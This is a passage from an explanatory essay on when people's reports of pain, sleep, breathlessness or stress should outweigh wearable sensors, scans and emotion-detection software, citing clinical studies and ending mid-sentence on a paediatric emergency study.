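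*The relevance of cardiac and gastric interoception for disordered eating behavior* found a similar result for the stomach. Participants drank water until they felt satisfied and then until they felt completely full. The correlation between their heartbeat accuracy and the amount they drank before feeling satisfied was 0.12, which could easily be chance. Insight into heartbeat sensing was also nearly uncorrelated with insight into stomach sensing, at −0.02.

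In a 2025 commentary on Schoeller's paper, Murphy agrees with much of the criticism of the tests but thinks it undermines the paper's own conclusion. If the heartbeat tasks are as bad as critics say, their weak correlations with other tests can't show that the underlying abilities are separate. This is fair, but it doesn't justify an assistant using a heartbeat score to judge a report of pain, because either the abilities are separate or nobody has measured them well enough to find the connection.

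*Interoception in migraine is characterised by normal accuracy but altered sensibility* found that people with a painful condition can sense their bodies with ordinary accuracy and still differ from others in how they rate that ability. *No Relationships Between the Within-Subjects' Variability of Pain Intensity Reports* found that people whose pain ratings varied a lot did not tend to vary more in their reports of other bodily sensations. Snell and colleagues found no significant link between anxiety and performance on their heartbeat tasks, so a user's anxiety is a poor reason to think they sense their body badly. However, their sample of 103 people was too small to rule out a small effect.

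Researchers can score how accurately people sense their heartbeats because a heart monitor provides the right answer, but no device does this for pain. Fatigue is no easier to score, since it may reflect short sleep, infection, low mood, hard work or all four.

### How expectation shapes sensation

Many researchers now think that the brain predicts what the body's state should be and combines that prediction with the signals it receives from the body. The migraine paper, for instance, describes interoceptive experience as influenced by both such predictions and sensations from the organs.

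The usual mathematical version is a weighted average:

perceived state = w × expected state + (1 − w) × incoming signal

The weight w is high when the expectation is firm and the signal is vague, and low when the signal is strong and clear. Suppose a man expects his heart to beat at 60 beats per minute and his body sends a vague signal that corresponds to 90. If his brain treats the expectation as twice as reliable as the signal, then w is two thirds and his heart will seem to beat at 70. After a sprint, the signal is so strong that his expectation hardly matters. This would help explain why people are so bad at sensing a resting heart but rarely miss a pounding one.

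A statin trial illustrates how much expectation can affect the symptoms people report. Wood, Howard and colleagues (2020), in *N-of-1 Trial of a Statin, Placebo, or No Treatment to Assess Side Effects*, recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because of side effects. Each person was due to spend four months on a statin, four on identical dummy tablets and four on no tablets, in random order. They rated their symptoms daily from 0 to 100. The average was 8.0 in months without tablets, 16.3 on the statin and 15.4 on the dummy. Taking either tablet roughly doubled the average score, and the increase on the dummy was about 90 per cent of the increase on the statin.

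These people were sincere, and their reports of how they felt may have been accurate, but their claim that the statin was to blame was mostly wrong. An assistant can accept that a user on new tablets is tired and still help them check the cause before they stop taking a medicine they need.

The trial can't show whether the tablets changed what people felt or only made them notice and record ordinary aches. It is also unclear whether the pacemaker patients' expectations changed how fast their hearts seemed to beat, or whether they felt nothing and made a sensible guess. The results of Desmedt and colleagues suggest that people guess a good deal, since they reported far fewer beats when they had to count only the ones they felt.

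The theory can also fit almost any result unless researchers measure the weights in advance. It can attribute a report that matches the sensor to a high weight on the signal, and one that doesn't to a high weight on the expectation. Even well-supported findings about expectation concern groups, so they don't establish that a particular user's chest pain comes from worry, and it would be dangerous for an assistant to assume so.

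### Low blood sugar, low oxygen and irregular heart rhythms

Some conditions reliably go unfelt in a substantial number of people, and these should influence an assistant much more than a general theory.

Falling blood sugar normally triggers a release of adrenaline, which produces warning signs while the person can still think clearly enough to eat something. Repeated lows weaken this response, so the warning comes later or not at all, and by then the brain may be too short of sugar to recognise the problem. Doctors call this impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia. Geddes, Schopman and colleagues (2008), in *Prevalence of impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia in adults with Type 1 diabetes*, surveyed 518 people at a hospital clinic and found it in about one in five. Avoiding lows for several weeks often partly reverses it, so a user who couldn't feel them last year may be able to now.

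Gold, MacLeod and Frier (1994), in *Frequency of Severe Hypoglycemia in Patients With Type I Diabetes With Impaired Awareness of Hypoglycemia*, followed 60 patients for a year. Of the 29 with impaired awareness, 66 per cent had at least one severe low, meaning one that required someone else's help, compared with 26 per cent of the other 31. Patients with impaired awareness averaged 2.8 severe lows a year, while the others averaged 0.5.

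Clinicians commonly identify these patients by asking them to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they can tell when a low is starting. A score of 4 or more suggests impaired awareness. In interoception research terms, these patients have poor accuracy but quite good insight. One self-report can therefore help show when another is unreliable. If a user whose monitor reads 52 has already told the assistant that they don't feel their lows, "I feel fine" is almost no evidence that the reading is wrong.

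Low oxygen can also go unnoticed, as doctors often saw during the Covid-19 pandemic. The urge to breathe depends heavily on carbon dioxide, and damaged lungs can sometimes still clear carbon dioxide while failing to take in enough oxygen. Busana, Gasperetti and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence and outcome of silent hypoxemia in COVID-19*, looked back at 213 patients who arrived at hospital with poor oxygen uptake, and found that 68 of them (32 per cent) weren't breathless. These patients were on average somewhat less ill than the breathless ones, so breathlessness gave some indication of severity. But patients could have low oxygen without feeling breathless, so someone with pneumonia who says "I'm breathing fine" still needs an oxygen check.

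Atrial fibrillation, which can cause strokes, is another example, and many people who have it feel nothing. Healey, Connolly and colleagues (2012), in *Subclinical Atrial Fibrillation and the Risk of Stroke*, studied 2,580 people aged 65 or over who had high blood pressure, a newly fitted pacemaker or defibrillator, and no known history of the condition. Within three months, the devices had recorded episodes of very fast atrial rhythm lasting more than six minutes in 10 per cent of them. This group later had about two and a half times the risk of a stroke or similar clot as the rest. The people studied were older and less healthy than the average smartwatch owner, so neither figure applies to a 30-year-old.

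People also feel irregular rhythms that aren't there. Strickberger, Ip and colleagues (2005), in *Relationship between atrial tachyarrhythmias and symptoms*, had pacemaker patients record their symptoms when they thought their rhythm was abnormal. Well over 90 per cent of the episodes the devices recorded came with no symptom, and most symptoms came when the devices recorded no episode. A flutter in the chest may still have another cause that deserves attention, such as extra beats. Whether or not someone feels a flutter, it takes a proper heart tracing to settle whether they have atrial fibrillation.

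### Sleepiness that stops rising

Sleep loss is different because people do feel it. What they miss is how much worse they are getting.

Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, kept 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38 in a laboratory. Thirty-five of them spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights, and the other 13 went without sleep for three nights. Throughout their waking hours, they rated their sleepiness and took tests of attention and memory. In one test they pressed a button whenever a counter appeared on a screen, and the researchers counted a lapse each time someone took more than half a second to respond.

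Lapses increased day after day in the groups with four and six hours in bed, and were still increasing at the end. By then the six-hour group was doing about as badly as people who had missed a whole night's sleep, and the four-hour group about as badly as people who had missed two. Sleepiness ratings, however, rose over the first few days and then almost levelled off, and the two groups' ratings didn't differ significantly. After two weeks, people whose attention had deteriorated badly reported feeling only slightly sleepy.

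The study is limited because its participants were young and healthy, pressing a button is different from driving, and people vary a lot in how well they cope with short sleep. It shows that the feeling of tiredness stops keeping pace with the impairment, perhaps because people compare today with yesterday and forget what being rested was like. It doesn't show that tired people are unaware of being tired, since the ratings did go up.

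The experiment is about as direct as laboratory evidence gets for a user who says "I'm fine to drive" after five nights of five hours' sleep. They may feel no worse than they did earlier in the week, but if the log is roughly right, the number of short nights is better evidence about their driving than how they feel. The experiment gives no reason to doubt someone who says they are too tired to drive. If they say so after a single bad night, they are reporting the part of the effect that people do notice.

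### Insomnia and who is right about the night

So far the instrument has usually been right about the body. Insomnia is harder to judge because the standard instrument may not detect something that the patient feels.

In a sleep laboratory, technicians record brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone, divide the night into 30-second pieces and label each as wake or a stage of sleep. Carskadon, Dement and colleagues (1976) compared such recordings with the estimates of 122 people in *Self-reports versus sleep laboratory findings in 122 drug-free subjects with complaints of chronic insomnia*. Most thought they had taken longer to fall asleep, and had slept less, than the recordings showed. Later studies have repeatedly found the same pattern, and doctors came to call the more extreme cases "sleep misperception", a name that implies the recording is right and the patient is wrong.

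Finer measurements give reason to doubt that assumption. *NREM sleep EEG frequency spectral correlates of sleep complaints in primary insomnia subtypes* (Krystal, Edinger and colleagues, 2002) examined how much fast and slow activity the sleeping brain produces, which the 30-second labels largely ignore. It compared 20 normal sleepers with 12 people who complained of insomnia but whose recordings looked normal. Outside dreaming sleep, those 12 had less of the slow activity typical of deep sleep and more fast activity, which is closer to what a waking brain produces. The difference didn't appear in another 18 patients, whose ordinary recordings already showed poor sleep.

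For *Conscious experiences and high-density EEG patterns predicting subjective sleep depth*, Stephan, Lecci and colleagues (2021) recorded brain activity from many points on the scalp in 20 good sleepers and 10 people with sleep misperception. They woke the sleepers 787 times in all and asked how deeply they had been sleeping. The people with misperception more often said they had been awake when the recording showed sleep. In both groups, non-dreaming sleep felt lighter when fast brain activity was more widespread. Even the good sleepers felt they slept most deeply while dreaming and most lightly in the first two hours of non-dreaming sleep, which is described in textbooks as the deepest.

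These studies are small, and fast activity in a sleeping brain isn't the same as lying awake, so they don't show that the patients were awake all along. A patient who reports two hours of sleep may well have slept for six by any reasonable definition. But something measurable seems to accompany their impression, so "you actually slept well" is a bad summary. Sensing the body well may not help either. Seo and colleagues found that, among 70 healthy adults, better heartbeat detection was associated with worse sleep on a wrist monitor, particularly in anxious people.

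When a user says "I was awake all night" and their ring shows seven hours of sleep, an assistant should believe that the night felt wakeful and was unrefreshing. It shouldn't conclude that the user didn't sleep at all, but it has even less reason to treat the ring's data as proof that they're wrong, because a ring doesn't record brain waves and couldn't detect the activity that Krystal and Stephan measured. If the pattern continues for weeks, the user may have insomnia even if the ring gives good sleep scores, since doctors diagnose insomnia mainly from what patients say about their nights and days.

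### Difficulty naming feelings

Some people have difficulty identifying and describing their emotions, a trait psychologists call alexithymia. It varies by degree, so most people have a little of it. In *Disentangling interoceptive abilities in alexithymia* (2021), Scarpazza, Zangrossi and colleagues gave 182 healthy adults a standard 20-item questionnaire, and 22 (12 per cent) scored in the high range. In other studies, the figure for the general population is about 10 per cent, so a widely used assistant will have many users with high alexithymia.

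One popular explanation is that people with alexithymia struggle to name their emotions because they can't sense the bodily changes that go with them. The evidence is mixed. *Is Alexithymia Characterised by Impaired Interoception* (2018) tested 287 people and found that those with more alexithymia were worse at counting their heartbeats after the analysis adjusted for other influences on their scores. But a meta-analysis of 78 experiments, described in Dolan (2026), *Popular psychology task fails to link heartbeat perception with anxiety and depression*, found no association between alexithymia and heartbeat counting. Its individual experiments were far too small to detect a weak effect, and all of them used heartbeat counting, so the disagreement may have more to do with the task than with alexithymia.

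Scarpazza and colleagues suggest instead that people with alexithymia may receive bodily signals well enough but be unsure what to make of them. In their data, the match between people's confidence and their accuracy predicted alexithymia better than accuracy itself did. Like the other studies, theirs has the weakness of measuring accuracy by heartbeat counting. The alexithymia questionnaire also, oddly, relies on people who are supposedly bad at describing their feelings to describe that difficulty accurately.

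Whatever its cause, alexithymia is a reason to be careful about relying on emotion words. If a user has said that they often can't tell what they are feeling, "I'm calm" is less informative than it would be from someone else. An assistant could ask about things that are easier to observe, such as whether their jaw is tight, or whether they have eaten or been snapping at people. The user may recognise how they feel from those details without having to name it first.

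The user's difficulty in naming emotions doesn't make a wristband any better at detecting them, so the app's high stress score may still be wrong. Alexithymia also doesn't give an assistant grounds to doubt a report of pain. The questionnaire is mainly about emotions, and someone who can't tell whether they are sad or angry may have no trouble telling that their knee hurts. An assistant also shouldn't infer alexithymia from a few short answers, since people say "fine" for many other reasons.

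## Check what the sensor or model measures

A person who senses their body poorly can still be right when a device disagrees with them, because the device may be inaccurate or measure something else. An assistant can judge the data better if it knows what the device physically measures, what its software infers from that, what the makers tested the inference against, and who they tested it on.

A continuous glucose monitor does fairly well on this check. A thin filament under the skin carries an enzyme that reacts with glucose and produces a small current, which software converts into a glucose level. Manufacturers test the result against blood samples from people with diabetes, and current models are typically off by around 8 to 10 per cent. Known weaknesses include a lag of several minutes between glucose in the blood and glucose in the fluid under the skin, and false lows that can occur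 when someone lies on the sensor. If a reading of 52 is wrong by 10 per cent, the true level is between 47 and 58, which is still low. If someone has been lying on the sensor, a finger-prick test will reveal the mistake in a minute.

Stress scores are much harder to defend.

### From heartbeats to the word "stress"

A watch that reports stress starts from the time between heartbeats. One common measure of heart rate variability, known as RMSSD, compares each gap with the next:

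RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences between successive gaps)

If three gaps between heartbeats last 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds, the differences between successive gaps are 50 and 60, and RMSSD, the root mean square of those differences, is about 55. If the heart speeds up and the gaps shrink to 500, 505 and 498, RMSSD falls to about 6. Real devices apply the same arithmetic to far more beats.

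Much of the quick variation in the time between heartbeats at rest comes from the vagus nerve, which slows the heart by an amount that rises and falls with each breath. When the body prepares for effort, this influence weakens, so the heart beats faster and more evenly. RMSSD, which measures this variation, can therefore fall during exercise, a fever, an argument or an exciting football match. As with heart rate, you can't identify the cause from the number alone.

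A motion sensor can help show when exercise has raised the wearer's heart rate, and Garmin's watches give no stress score while the wearer is active. It helps less just after a run, when the wearer is standing still but their heart is still racing. It can't separate excitement from distress, since a person on a sofa may move as little during a thriller as during an argument. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which physiological measures were associated with both pleasant and unpleasant feelings in daily life. It also describes a study of people who wore a Garmin watch after a vaccination. Their heart rates and stress scores stayed raised for some time, even among those who reported no side effects.

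### What the students felt and what their watches recorded

Siepe, Eiko Fried and their colleagues at Leiden University compared such scores with what people said they felt. They gave students in the Netherlands a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days and sent four surveys a day to their phones. Students rated statements such as "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the watch's stress and energy scores over the half hour around each answer, then compared each student's answers with that student's own average. This kept a habitually anxious student with a slow pulse from distorting the result.

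The study started with 1,193 students and excluded anyone with less than a quarter of the necessary data, which left up to 781. "Body battery" is Garmin's estimate of how much energy the wearer has left. In the fourth column, 1 or −1 would mean a perfect correlation between the rating and the watch's measurement, and 0 would mean no correlation.

| Student's rating | Watch output | Students | Strength of link | When the rating rose by one point |
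|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel stressed right now" | Stress score (0–100) | 730 | 0.026 | Score about 0.5 points higher |
| "I feel tired right now" | Body battery (0–100) | 781 | −0.082 | Score about 1.6 points lower |
| "Last night, I slept well" | Hours of sleep | 709 | 0.26 | About 20 minutes more sleep |

On these figures, the watch's stress score would rise by about three points out of 100 if a student's reported stress went from none to the maximum. Time of day mattered far more, since scores were about 20 points higher in the afternoon than in the morning. Without time of day in the model, the students' ratings accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in the watch's scores. The link between ratings and scores also varied from person to person. If it follows a bell curve across students, as the analysis assumed, then for roughly a third of them the score tended to fall when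 their reported stress rose.

Gizmodo's *New Study Finds Smartwatches Aren’t That Good at Measuring Stress* quotes Fried's description of the correlation between the watch's stress scores and students' own ratings as "basically zero". That holds up well within the study, because Siepe and colleagues tried 15 ways of lining up the two sets of data and the result barely changed. The ratings may still explain part of the weak correlation. Students answered a single question about stress, and most were rarely stressed, with an average of 2.4 out of 7, so there was little variation for the watch to detect. The watch's raw scores were also odd, with more than half in the "rest" band and a cluster at exactly 25, the highest score that doesn't count as stress. The researchers wonder whether Garmin designed the scoring this way to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed, but the algorithm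 is secret.

The participants were also young, about 80 per cent were women, and the study excluded people with moderate or severe depression. The watch dates from 2018. A newer device could score better, but a company that claims its device does should be able to produce a similar comparison.

Siepe and colleagues don't conclude that the stress score is useless or even incorrect, since it might measure physical strain quite well and help predict someone's health while having little to do with feeling stressed. That seems right, and it makes the label the main problem. VU Amsterdam quotes a researcher, Van der Mee, who wants a more neutral term than "stress" but says Dutch doesn't have one yet. Fried goes further in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*, saying there is "no such thing as objective data" because of measurement errors and gaps. That is too sweeping,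 since a glucose reading also has errors and gaps but is still a good measurement of glucose.

However, a University of Vermont study suggested that data from an Oura ring during sleep could detect changes in people's stress, according to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado. Sleep is a sensible time to measure because the wearer isn't climbing stairs or drinking coffee. A slow change over several weeks is also easier to detect than how someone felt at a particular moment.

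When a user says "I'm calm" but their stress score is high, the score gives the assistant almost no evidence about how they feel. It shows only that their heart was beating fast and evenly.

### Sleep trackers and the hours spent awake

Sleep duration did best in the Leiden study, even though the watch recorded how long students slept and the students rated how well they slept. A watch or ring estimates sleep from movement and heartbeat, using software that its makers train on sleep-laboratory recordings labelled by technicians.

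Schyvens and colleagues (2025) tested six wrist devices in this way on 62 adults, including models from Apple, Fitbit, WHOOP and Garmin. Every device correctly identified more than 90 per cent of sleep, but only 29 to 52 per cent of wakefulness. If someone lies awake for one of eight hours in bed, a device that detects 40 per cent of wakefulness will log 36 minutes of that hour as sleep. Its overall accuracy can still look high, because labelling the whole night as sleep would be correct for seven of the eight hours.

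Researchers therefore prefer a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. For sleep stages, the six devices scored from 0.21 to 0.53. The Vivosmart 4, which the Leiden students wore, scored lowest.

Robbins and colleagues (2024) got better results from 35 healthy adults wearing an Oura ring, a Fitbit and an Apple Watch. All three devices detected at least 95 per cent of sleep. For individual stages, the ring was right 76 to 80 per cent of the time, while the Apple Watch ranged from 86 per cent for its best stage to about 50 per cent for deep sleep. Oura funded the study. Trained technicians typically agree on the label for a little over four in five pieces of a recording, so no device could be expected to reach 100 per cent.

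These errors matter in two conflicts an assistant is likely to meet. Trackers are least accurate for people who lie awake without moving, and those are the people likely to say they hardly slept. Trackers tend to count this wakefulness as sleep. The same error counts against the user who feels fine to drive after five nights of five hours' logged sleep, because the real total may be lower, which strengthens the case for caution. In either case, an assistant shouldn't rely much on the minutes of deep sleep.

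### Oxygen readings on darker skin

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip. Blood carrying more oxygen absorbs less red light, so the device estimates oxygen from the ratio of how strongly the two signals pulse with each heartbeat. To convert that ratio into a percentage, manufacturers lower the oxygen of healthy volunteers in a laboratory, measure the oxygen in blood from their arteries, and fit a curve linking the ratio to those measurements. For decades, very few of those volunteers had dark skin. Melanin, the skin's pigment, also absorbs light, and readings tend to be too high on darker skin.

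Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings from hospital patients with blood samples taken within minutes of the readings. When the oximeter read 92 to 96 per cent, which would worry few doctors, the true oxygen level was sometimes below 88 per cent, which is dangerously low. This happened in 3.6 per cent of the samples from white patients and 11.7 per cent of those from Black patients. Hospital records give race, not skin colour, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of pigment.

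In January 2025, US regulators proposed that makers of medical oximeters test them on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. The previous recommendation was ten people, at least two of them with dark skin. Most watches measure oxygen at the wrist from reflected light, which gives a weaker signal. Companies also often sell the feature for general wellness, which puts it outside the rules for medical devices.

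People with low oxygen don't always feel breathless. If a dark-skinned user with pneumonia says "I'm breathing fine" and has an oxygen reading of 94, both the report and the reading may be falsely reassuring. An assistant that only looks for conflicts would miss the problem because the two agree. If the same user says they are struggling to breathe, a reading of 94 is a poor reason to reassure them.

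### Software and scans that score pain

The question is different when a user rates their pain at 8 but camera software labels their face calm, because developers have mostly built such software for people who can't rate their own pain.

PainChek, a phone app for assessing pain in people with dementia, is a prominent example. According to *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, a carer scans the person's face for three seconds, and software looks for nine facial movements associated with pain. The carer then fills in a checklist of 33 other signs in areas such as voice, movement and behaviour. Each sign adds one point. A total of 7 to 11 counts as mild pain, 12 to 15 as moderate, and 16 or more as severe. Someone with all nine facial signs and no others would score only "mild", and 33 of the 42 possible points depend on what a trained person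 notices.

The PainChek app is already widely used. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* draws on more than two million PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The FDA (2025), which regulates medical devices in the US, has authorised the app for non-verbal nursing home residents with moderate to severe dementia. Under this authorisation, only trained professionals may use the app, and its labelling must state that it isn't a stand-alone diagnostic tool. PainChek says the app also meets regulatory standards in Canada, Singapore and the European Union.

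The US trial compared PainChek with the Abbey Pain Scale, an older checklist that carers fill in by observation. PainChek's support page *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices* gives the results. Two raters assessed each of 103 residents at the same time, one with each tool, without seeing each other's scores. The raters agreed in about 93 per cent of cases of no pain, 69 per cent of mild pain, 75 per cent of moderate pain and 83 per cent of severe pain. The figure for mild pain missed the trial's target, and there were too few severe cases to conclude much about them. When raters repeated the PainChek assessment, the two results fell into the same category two thirds of the time, but only a quarter of the time for severe pain.

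*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) reports that the app was more consistent than the Abbey scale, with a test-retest score of 0.73 against 0.59. It also reports a predictive value of only 38 per cent for severe pain, so an Abbey rater would confirm fewer than four in ten of the app's "severe" results. Two of the paper's five authors work for PainChek. A larger problem is that nobody in the trial knew how much pain the residents felt. The trial compared one set of observations with another, which is probably the best anyone can do for people who can't say how they feel.

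Other approved devices use body signals to measure the response to painful stimuli in patients under general anaesthesia. An order in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, requires makers to warn doctors about medical conditions and treatments that could mask pain, and allows doctors to use the output only alongside other information. *Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026) describes new facial software at the University of Virginia, which also focuses on patients who can't report their own pain.

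Developers usually acknowledge this limit. *AVPENet*, which presents a system for estimating pain from faces and sounds such as groans, calls self-report the gold standard for patients who can communicate. *Faces of Pain in Dementia* explains that self-report isn't the gold standard in advanced dementia, because people's answers are often unreliable. If an adult who can speak rates their pain at 8, a calm face is therefore weak evidence against that rating.

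*An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (Wager and colleagues, 2013) describes four experiments that scanned the brains of 114 healthy people. The researchers looked for a pattern of brain activity that predicted how much pain people reported when a device heated their skin, then tested the pattern on new volunteers. It distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with at least 94 per cent sensitivity and specificity, meaning that it rarely missed pain or raised a false alarm. It also weakened when volunteers received a strong opioid. Specificity fell to 73 per cent when the pattern was used to distinguish heat pain from the distress of looking at a photograph of an ex-partner after a recent break-up.

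Brief heat on healthy skin is very different from ten years of back pain. In 2017 a task force of the International Association for the Study of Pain concluded that brain imaging wasn't reliable enough to support or dispute a person's claim to be in chronic pain, in a clinic or in court. It still considered scans useful for studying how pain arises and for developing treatments.

### Emotions from faces and body signals

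Software that names emotions is usually built on the assumption that each emotion has a recognisable outward pattern. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett and colleagues (2019), who began with differing views, reviewed more than 1,000 papers to examine that assumption for faces. They found that adults scowl in fewer than a third of the moments when they are angry. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have stomach ache, so a system that equates scowls with anger would miss most anger and wrongly label many people as angry. Faces do carry some information, since people scowl more often when angry than chance would predict. A friend can interpret a scowl by drawing on what they know of the situation, but a camera usually records only the face.

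Body signals are harder to fake than a smile, and many engineers see this as their great advantage. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls them a "direct, involuntary window into emotional states". It tests 16 kinds of model on 19 public datasets with recordings of blood flow, sweat or both. The models only have to decide whether a person's arousal is high or low and whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. When the researchers trained models on one kind of dataset and tested them on another, the F1 score was between about 0.72 and 0.81. This score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect model would get 1.

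This is respectable, but a two-way choice is much easier than telling fear from anger or excitement. Fifteen of the 19 datasets had fewer than 50 participants, and most came from laboratories, where people watched film clips or did mental arithmetic.

The labels are a bigger worry. In ten datasets they came from participants' reports, and in one from experts. In the other eight they were based on the task, so a person giving a speech was labelled stressed because speeches were assumed to be stressful. Someone who loves public speaking would get the wrong label, and a model that correctly detected their pleasure would be scored as wrong.

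Several of the same researchers are more cautious in *AnnoSense* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). They adopt Barrett's theory that the brain constructs an emotion by interpreting bodily sensations in light of past experience and the situation. If that is right, a racing heart could be part of dread for one person and delight for another, and improving the sensor would not show which. *AnnoSense* also finds that today's commercial systems lack the sensitivity and knowledge of context needed to identify emotions, a limitation that would remain even if Barrett's theory were wrong.

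### Whether a detector can overrule the reports it learned from

Suppose a company develops a watch that detects pain. It has to rely on people's own reports, so engineers adjust the software until its output matches them. They then test the watch on new people and count every mismatch with those people's reports as a software error. If the finished watch later disagrees with a user about how much something hurts, its test results give no reason to believe the watch over the user, because they measure only how often it agreed with people like the user.

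This circularity argument applies only when the detector and the person disagree about the same experience. It doesn't apply to a glucose monitor, because its makers checked it against blood. Training a model on tasks or expert opinions also avoids the circularity, but it is less useful because it replaces what people say they feel with what somebody else thinks they should feel. Developers might train a model to treat giving a speech as stressful, for example, but the main evidence that speeches are stressful comes from people's own reports.

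A single rating is noisy, because people answer in a hurry, misread the scale or don't think very hard. A model trained on thousands of ratings can average out much of that noise, so in principle it could give a better estimate of someone's pain than the number they have just typed.

The reply works only if the model is very good. Suppose that two ratings of the same feeling by the same person correlate at q, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means pure noise. A single rating then accounts for a share q of the variation in the feeling itself. If the software's output correlates at c with people's ratings, it accounts for a share c²/q. The software is the better guide when c²/q is greater than q, which simplifies to

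c > q

To be more accurate than people's ratings, the software has to correlate with them more strongly than repeated ratings correlate with each other. If repeated ratings correlate at 0.7, the software's correlation with them must be above 0.7. The stress scores in the Leiden study correlated with the students' ratings at about 0.03, so they could be more accurate than those ratings only if the ratings were almost entirely random error.

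The calculation assumes that people's mistakes are random and unrelated to their body signals. If everyone in the training data understates their pain by two points, the model learns to understate it too, and more data won't help. An easier way to reduce noise is to ask again. The average of three ratings that each have a q of 0.6 has a q of about 0.82, if the feeling hasn't changed between ratings.

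Poor predictions don't prove that people's reports are bad. In *Translating Emotions to Annotations*, Singh, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025) cite a comparison of three ways of labelling emotion data, in which participants' own labels were the hardest to predict from their body signals. They attribute this to the uncertainty that people's perceptions and interpretations add. That may be part of the reason, but the result would look the same if the reports were accurate and the signals didn't reflect what people felt.

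Placebo studies test the argument because they make a good detector disagree with people's reports. Zunhammer and colleagues (2018) combined brain scans of 603 healthy people from 20 studies. Placebo treatments moderately reduced the pain that people reported but hardly changed the brain pattern that Wager's group had found. The more natural reading is that the pattern mostly follows the processing of signals from the skin, while the placebo changed other parts of what makes pain hurt. Someone who trusted the scanner could instead say that these people were in just as much pain and only thought it had eased. The scans can't show which reading is right, because the evidence that the pattern measures pain depended on people's reports.

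A detector could still be more accurate than a person's report if the feeling were faint, the answer careless and the signal very strong. But the companies that sell stress, energy and mood labels haven't shown that their detectors are more accurate than people's own reports.

### What X-rays revealed when a model learned from patients

Learning from self-reports can also make a measurement much better. One example is osteoarthritis of the knee, a disease that wears away the joint. Doctors grade its severity from X-rays, commonly on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, even when their X-rays have the same grade. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), this gap had led some people to wonder whether something outside the knee, such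 as stress, was making Black patients' pain worse.

Pierson and colleagues (2021) suspected that the grades might be missing something. They used data from 4,172 US patients who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The patients had filled in a questionnaire about pain in each knee during everyday movements, and radiologists had graded their X-rays. The researchers trained a neural network on about 25,000 X-rays to predict the patients' pain scores instead of the radiologists' grades, then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients.

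Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the network's predictions reduced that gap by 43 per cent, while adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced it by only 9 per cent, which is why the cause had seemed to lie outside the knee. The network's predictions also accounted for more of the gap for patients on lower incomes (32 per cent, against 16 for the grades) and for those without a college degree (30 per cent against 8). The X-rays therefore showed something associated with these patients' pain that the standard grades had left out.

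The network might have predicted more pain for Black patients based on signs of race in the image. To check for this, the researchers looked at Black patients alone and found that the network still predicted pain better than the grades did. It also still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education. Networks trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, while networks trained on racially mixed groups of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much.

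How damage is measured could affect who gets a new knee, because patients with worse grades are more likely to receive one. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that selected patients with severe pain and severe damage. When they measured damage with the network instead of the grades, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11 to 22 per cent. They call the simulation speculative, since they couldn't observe how surgeons decide or whether the extra patients would benefit. They also couldn't tell which features of the knee the network was using, and all their data came from one research project.

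More than half of the racial gap remained unexplained. UNC School of Medicine's *Drs. Amanda Nelson, Kelli Allen comment on a study* reports the view that anyone seeking a solution will also have to consider psychological and social factors, including the stress caused by racism. The network's results are compatible with this view, but they show that the knee itself accounts for much more of the gap than doctors could see from the grades.

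The network would still be a poor measure of one person's pain. It accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in pain scores (a correlation of about 0.4), against 10 per cent for the radiologists' grades. By the test above, it would be more accurate than a patient's own answers only if those answers were very unreliable, and questionnaires with several items are usually far more reliable than that. The network is more useful for checking whether something in the joint could be causing the pain, which patients can't tell by introspection.

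If a user tells an assistant that their knee is agonizing and uploads an X-ray report that describes mild arthritis, the assistant should accept that the knee hurts. It also shouldn't conclude that stress must be the cause, because the X-ray grade may not reflect all the damage.

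## See which source predicted outcomes better in hospitals, cancer care and sport

A stress score might predict illness well even if it is a poor guide to feelings, and so might a mother's remark that her child isn't right. The best way to find out is to record the person's report alongside a measurement or a professional's rating, then see what happens to the patient.

Nearly all of this research comes from hospitals and clinics. It usually compares a person's report with vital signs taken by a nurse or with a doctor's judgement, and rarely with data from a watch, so an assistant should apply its findings with some care.

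### When a parent says a child is getting worse

In 2020 a health service in Melbourne gave its staff a question for the caregivers of sick children: "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" Once a child had been through triage, the first sorting of patients by urgency, staff were to ask it each time they were about to measure the child's vital signs. *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results over 26 months. Of 73,845 eligible emergency department visits, 24,239 had at least one recorded answer. Caregivers gave 189,708 answers in all, according to HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025).

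Under 5 per cent of those answers were "yes", but staff asked many families several times, and 19.5 per cent of the children had a caregiver who said yes at least once. Don't Forget the Bubbles' *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, a review on a website for children's doctors, takes the lower figure as a sign that families were selective. By the higher figure, they were neither alarmist nor especially selective for an emergency department.

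Of the children with a worried caregiver, 6.9 per cent went into intensive care, compared with 1.8 per cent of the others. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the odds ratio is
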